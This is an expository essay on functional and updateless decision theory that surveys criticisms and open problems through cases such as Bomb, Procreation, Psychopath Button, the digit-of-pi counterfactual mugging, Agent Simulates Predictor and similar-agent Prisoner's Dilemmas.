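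Wei Dai pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty box, the forecast depended on the function's output for "no bomb". The output for "bomb" then affects only the real agent's choice, so an updateless agent takes Right. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether she is the simulated one. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* avoids the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing exactly this bomb, without specifying how the forecast is made. FDT then recommends Left.

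Demski accepts that recommendation. He compares the agent to a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. Vaniver compares her to someone who boards a plane that crashes. But the gambler and the passenger choose before they know the result. The agent in Bomb has read the note, so she is more like a passenger who learns at the gate that her plane will crash and boards it anyway.

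Vaniver's other example avoids this problem. A predictor offers an agent $2 if she calls a fair coin correctly and asks for $1 if she doesn't, but it pays out only to people who would pay when they lose. Being willing to pay is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. After losing, she knows that paying will bring her nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep the dollar. An agent who follows the principle therefore can't profit from the bet. Another commenter noted that the hitchhiker also violates the principle when she pays the driver.

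The size of the stakes may also distort people's judgment. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. A commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, Left then costs $10 on average and Right costs about $100. This makes choosing Left seem less unreasonable, but an agent who sees the fine in Left and still takes it loses $900 more than if she had taken Right.

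Nor does every such case depend on a freak mistake. In *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes only those who would cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. If waking is worth *W* and keeping the leg is worth *L*, cutting is the better policy when

0.999 × (*W* − *L*) > 0.001 × *W*

which holds when *W* is more than about 1.001 × *L*. Fiona therefore wakes up and, thirty years later, cuts off her leg. Here the defender can't say that the bad outcome almost never happens, since nearly every functional agent wakes up and loses a leg. She can only say that most people who would keep their legs never wake.

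*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that objections like Bomb overlook the dependence between agent and predictor that the story assumes. But MacAskill grants that the predictor ran a simulation and denies that this matters once the agent has seen the bomb. Like Schwarz with the transparent boxes, he judges her choice by the situation she observes, while Demski judges it across all the situations that her function governs. Demski notes that game theorists similarly distinguish a strategy that is best from the start of a game from one that is also best from every later point.

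### Procreation

Schwarz argues that FDT can make its followers worse off. In his Procreation case, Fiona follows FDT and has children because her father may have followed it when he faced the same choice. Her life is miserable, while Carl, who doesn't follow FDT, has no children and is happy.

A defender of functional decision theory can say that taking Left is the agent's best policy in Bomb. This defense isn't available in Procreation, because the agent's birth depended on her father's disposition, not her own.

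Two commenters thought the comparison was unfair or impossible. One argued that if every ancestor faced the same choice for the same reason, there must have been a first one whose existence didn't depend on that choice. That ancestor would have had no children, so nobody after him would exist. The other said the payoffs differ between the theories, since Carl chooses between a good life and a bad one, while Fiona chooses between a bad life and none.

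Schwarz answered that the agent needs only some reason to believe her father faced the same choice. The infinite regress therefore doesn't arise, and causal and evidential theorists can analyse the case without paradox. As for the payoffs, Fiona faces "no life at all" only in her own hypotheticals. She is alive when she chooses, and she would be happier without children.

### Which theory the arguments support

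*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* separates two issues that FDT combines: whether an agent sticks to the policy she would have chosen in advance, and what she supposes would change if she had a different policy. The arguments from precommitment and free information concern only the first issue, so they support updateless EDT and Meacham's cohesive theory as much as they support FDT. The argument from self-endorsement also gives FDT little advantage over these theories, since an agent who already does what she would have bound herself to do has little reason to replace her theory.

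Only the argument from winnings could favour FDT in particular, and only in problems where theories that choose policies disagree:

| How the agent evaluates policies | Predictor computed her function before she was born | Smoking lesion, when she can't tell whether she has it |
|---|---|---|
| By their causal effects | Both boxes | Smokes |
| As evidence | One box | Refrains |
| As outputs of her function | One box | Smokes |

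Fiona earns more than the causal agent from the predictor. In the lesion problem, she gets $1,000 more by smoking than she would by refraining, whether or not she has the lesion. But people who refrain live longer on average, so an evidential theorist can claim that refraining scores higher. To score Fiona higher, one must first accept that her choice has no bearing on the lesion and should get no credit or blame for it.

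## Cases on which functional decision theorists disagree

People who accept the functional approach agree that an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is accurate, but they disagree about other problems. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Wei Dai suspects that MIRI was wrong to present FDT as a clear advance. He thinks the more interesting result was that decision theory now has many open problems instead of one, and he is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. In the four cases below, the advice depends on something that the user must supply because the published theory does not specify it.

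### Psychopath Button

In a case that the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would prefer a world without them, but she is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Levinstein and Soares discuss the case without giving utilities, so suppose that pressing is worth 10 to her if she is not a psychopath and −100 if she is, that not pressing is worth 0, and that 5% of people are psychopaths.

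The graph that Levinstein and Soares find most natural is

Psychopath or not ← FDT(P, G) → Act

They reason that psychopaths just are people who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances, and that an agent's decision function determines how she would act. When Fiona supposes that her function returns "press", she therefore also supposes that she is a psychopath. If she is 95% sure of this in the hypothetical, pressing is worth 0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10 = −94.5, so she refrains. (Carl, on Joyce's account, becomes nearly sure that he won't press, but he may still do so with a small probability.)

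In a footnote, Levinstein and Soares mention another way to draw the graph, modelled on their treatment of Murder Lesion:

Psychopath or not → Act ← FDT(P, G)

Here Fiona's output has no effect on whether she is a psychopath. Suppose, as in that model, that FDT's advice controls her act with probability 1 − *y*. Recommending "press" then adds

(1 − *y*) × [0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10] = 4.5 × (1 − *y*)

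and recommending "refrain" adds nothing, so Fiona presses.

But this fits badly with the story's correlation between pressing and being a psychopath, because most of the people who pressed on FDT's advice would not be psychopaths. To restore the correlation, suppose that 90% of psychopaths but only 1% of other people can bring themselves to follow advice to press. The expected value of that advice is then 0.05 × 0.9 × (−100) + 0.95 × 0.01 × 10, or about −4.4, so Fiona refrains after all.

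If everyone can follow the advice, pressing is better only if the probability that Fiona is a psychopath, in the hypothetical where she presses, is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. She should therefore refrain even if supposing that she presses raises that probability only from 5% to 10%.

Whether it should rise at all may depend on what determines who the button kills. If the button kills everyone who would press it, Fiona's output determines whether she dies. If it scans for an inborn brain trait, her output doesn't affect the result. The answer is less clear if psychopathy means a general pattern of behaviour, which includes how she treats her friends and whether she keeps promises. A different output for the button would then make her a psychopath only if many of her other outputs changed with it, and the theory leaves open whether they would.

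### A mugging with a digit of pi

In counterfactual mugging with a physical coin, updateless and functional agents pay $100 after tails because they still give heads a probability of one half. A variant replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi, which the agent chooses so that the predictor can't pick one that suits her. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks for $100. If it is even, she gives the agent $10,000, provided that the agent would have paid on odd. The two compute the digit and find that it is odd.

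Let *e* be the probability of "even" in the agent's initial beliefs. With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is worth

*e* × $10,000 − (1 − *e*) × $100

which is positive when *e* is above 1 in 101, or about 1%.

| What her initial beliefs contain | *e* | Value of paying | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the digit | 0.5 | $4,950 | Pay |
| A result of "odd" from a method that is 99% reliable | 0.01 | $1 | Pay |
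| A result of "odd" from a method that is 99.5% reliable | 0.005 | −$49.50 | Refuse |
| The digit itself | 0 | −$100 | Refuse |

The initial probability is one half for a physical coin, but for the digit of pi it depends on how much mathematics counts as initial knowledge. An ideally coherent agent is certain of every mathematical truth from the start, so she pays when the predictor uses a coin and refuses when the predictor uses pi. A real agent knows only some mathematics, and neither UDT nor FDT includes a rule for how much of that knowledge she should set aside.

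Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes that the agent choose its policy early and carry it out late. His agent uses logical induction, the market in mathematical claims, and runs the market for *n* stages. At an earlier stage, *f*(*n*), it uses the current prices to pick a policy, which takes the final prices as input and returns an act. This agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard to compute by stage *f*(*n*).

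For example, suppose the market runs for 1,048,576 stages and needs 1,000 of them to compute the digit. If *f*(*n*) is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, the agent picks its policy at stage 20 and pays. If *f*(*n*) is the square root, it picks its policy at stage 1,024, when it already knows the digit, and refuses. Choosing earlier lets the agent cooperate even when the digit is easier to compute, but the prices at stage 20 may be very unreliable. Demski calls his method a "dirty trick" because it includes no principled way to choose *f*.

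Richard Ngo suggested in a comment that the agent could use an even earlier stage to decide how to use stage *f*(*n*). With the logarithm, that would be around stage 4. Martín Soto replied that each added layer protects the agent from learning too much but also leaves the decision to a more ignorant version of itself. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent could know which information to ignore only by luck or by having already thought about it. Demski hopes human intuitions can help guide which facts to set aside. He warns that an AI that ignores too much could give control to beings that people don't think exist, while one that ignores too little could miss chances to cooperate.

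A commenter on Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposes instead that an agent should update on her own computations but not on her observations. She then pays if the predictor uses a coin but refuses if it uses a digit of pi. The commenter accepts the loss in the pi case because such muggings seem rare and an agent who expected one could commit in advance to paying. In return, the commenter hopes the agent will never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly.

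Soto objects that there is no sharp line between computation and observation. Drescher made a similar objection, using the example of reading a theorem off a screen. Soto also doubts that other agents would give up the bargaining advantages of ignoring some mathematics.

The rule may not achieve its purpose either. Suppose the predictor tells the agent that the digit is odd. Hearing this is an observation, so she doesn't update on it, and she pays. If she checks the digit herself, she updates and refuses. A predictor who foresees the check will give her nothing when the digit is even, so before the game she would pay up to $4,950 to make herself unable to check.

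Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, since she can learn anything and then respond as her earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but answered that the difficulty is that her earlier self has to decide which facts her later acts may depend on, and agents with different initial beliefs will decide differently.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, denies that an agent's earlier self has any authority over her later choices. Like Schwarz, he thinks an agent who can see into transparent boxes has no reason to choose as if she couldn't, though he allows that her earlier self might reasonably want her to believe in updatelessness. If he is right, no choice of initial beliefs gives the agent a reason to pay once she knows the digit.

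### Agent Simulates Predictor

More computing power can also hurt an agent. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem that Dai credits to Drescher, the agent can run a full simulation of Newcomb's predictor. She can't do the same to the agent, but she understands how it makes decisions. The agent may then lose as follows:

1. It simulates the predictor and learns whether box B is full.
2. It treats this as a settled mathematical fact and keeps it the same in both hypotheticals.
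3. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more, so it takes both.
4. The predictor can follow this argument without simulating anything, so she leaves box B empty.

The agent gets $1,000. An agent that was too slow to simulate her but believed her forecast depended on its function would have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

A functional agent avoids the second step if its graph has an arrow from its decision function to the forecast. It then recomputes the forecast for each output, as Fiona does when she can see a full box. The argument for the arrow is that the predictor reasons about how the agent chooses, so its forecast would have been different if that way of choosing led to one box. The argument against it is that the agent worked out the forecast as it might any other arithmetic result, without first working out its own choice. FDT has no rule for deciding whether the arrow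 belongs in the graph.

Demski's proposal to choose a policy early gets the agent the million but doesn't settle this. Suppose the predictor runs her own market for 500 stages. If the agent picks its policy at stage 20, it doesn't yet know her forecast, and she can rerun those 20 stages to see which policy it picked, so the best policy is to take one box. If she fills box B whenever she is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes just under 5% of the time, for an average of almost $1,000,050.

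In exchange, the agent has to choose while it knows less than the predictor and stick to its choice after learning that the box is full. Choosing at stage 20 would be too late against a predictor who runs only 10 stages.

Choosing a policy early doesn't prevent every failure. In Demski's Troll Bridge, an agent gets 5 for staying put and 10 for crossing a bridge. If the agent is crossing only as a random experiment, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Demski sketches an argument from Löb's theorem that the agent will eventually prove that crossing brings 0, and from then on will cross only at random. Choosing the policy earlier only delays this, because *f*(*n*), the stage at which the agent chooses, keeps growing. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment.

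Others ask whether losing to a weak predictor counts against an agent. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* suggests that it doesn't, because the predictor may misjudge an agent that is too complex, so the payoff depends on the agent's algorithm as well as its decision. One reply considers a long series of such problems, in which a predictor that uses logical induction learns any settled policy, whatever code produces it. On that view the problem is fair, because the payoff depends only on the policy.

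Dai answered that a problem is fair if it captures something about real problems, and he connected this one to bargaining. In a game he believes he was the first to describe, a person and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The person doesn't know how the agent works but has heard that it is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

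An agent that always wrote 5 would get $5 against anyone who anticipated this and wrote 5 in response. Against someone who writes 9 regardless, it would get nothing instead of the $1 it could have got by writing 1. As in a commitment race, which policy is better depends on whether the other player would have responded to the agent's policy.

### Players who are similar but not identical

In Topper's Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are 7 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection, 10 for a lone defector and 1 for a lone cooperator. Let *a* be the probability that the other player cooperates in the hypothetical where Fiona cooperates, and *b* the probability that the other player cooperates in the hypothetical where she defects. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 1 + 6*a* and defecting has an expected payoff of 4 + 6*b*, so she should cooperate when *a* − *b* is above one half.

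Functional theorists can agree on this calculation and still disagree about *a* − *b*. Levinstein and Soares would set it above zero for a decent but imperfect copy. Someone who reads FDT's notation strictly would set it at zero for any player with different beliefs or goals, like the players who wanted money for a hospital and an opera house. That theorist would always defect against such a player. A theorist who sets *a* − *b* at 0.1 also defects here, but cooperates in the million-dollar version, where the threshold is 0.001.

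Dai points out that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code. Whether another program's output matches the agent's is then a well-defined mathematical problem, even if a hard one. People can't read their own source code, so he asks how they are supposed to reason about such correlations.

He also lists a puzzle about mixed populations, which resembles the tournament where even a timeless agent would submit a causal program. Suppose 90% of players are functional and 10% are causal, and they meet in random pairs without being able to tell who is which. The functional players all produce the same output. They average 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4 if they cooperate and get 4 if they defect, so they cooperate. The causal players defect and average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

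Dai asks what this implies for a functional player, who might wish to become causal because switching alone would gain her about 3. But if the other functional players reason the same way and switch too, everyone will end up with 4. So even to decide whether to keep her theory, she has to estimate how much other people's choices depend on hers.

Differences in goals can be hard to identify even between exact copies. Dai observes that UDT assumes an agent has no "indexical" values, such as wanting money for *herself* and not for whoever fits some description. People do seem to have such values, and they cause trouble for an agent who expects to be copied. Suppose one copy will be able to take $10, but doing so will cost the other $30. Before the copying, the agent might care equally about both copies and want to forbid this. Afterwards, the copy with the choice wants the $10 for herself. The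 two copies have the same code and would describe their goals in the same words, but each wants a different person to have the money.

Demski suggests that his policy-choosing agents might cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma without determining how similar they are. Each could cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the probability it assigns to the other cooperating. If one expects the other to cooperate with 60% probability and so cooperates with 62%, the other might respond with 64%, and so on towards full cooperation. He presents this only as a plausible outcome. Either player could gain by cooperating slightly less than this rule requires, and he expects the outcome to change dramatically if the two choose their policies at different stages.

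Soto is more pessimistic about agents with different starting points. If one thinks 6 is a fair demand in Dai's number game and the other thinks 5 is, each may refuse to move, and both get nothing. He takes Yudkowsky to believe that sufficiently intelligent agents would avoid such losses. Soto replies that greater intelligence helps an agent beat a human at Go but not a copy of itself. He thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy, because agents who get better at coordinating also get better at tricking each other.
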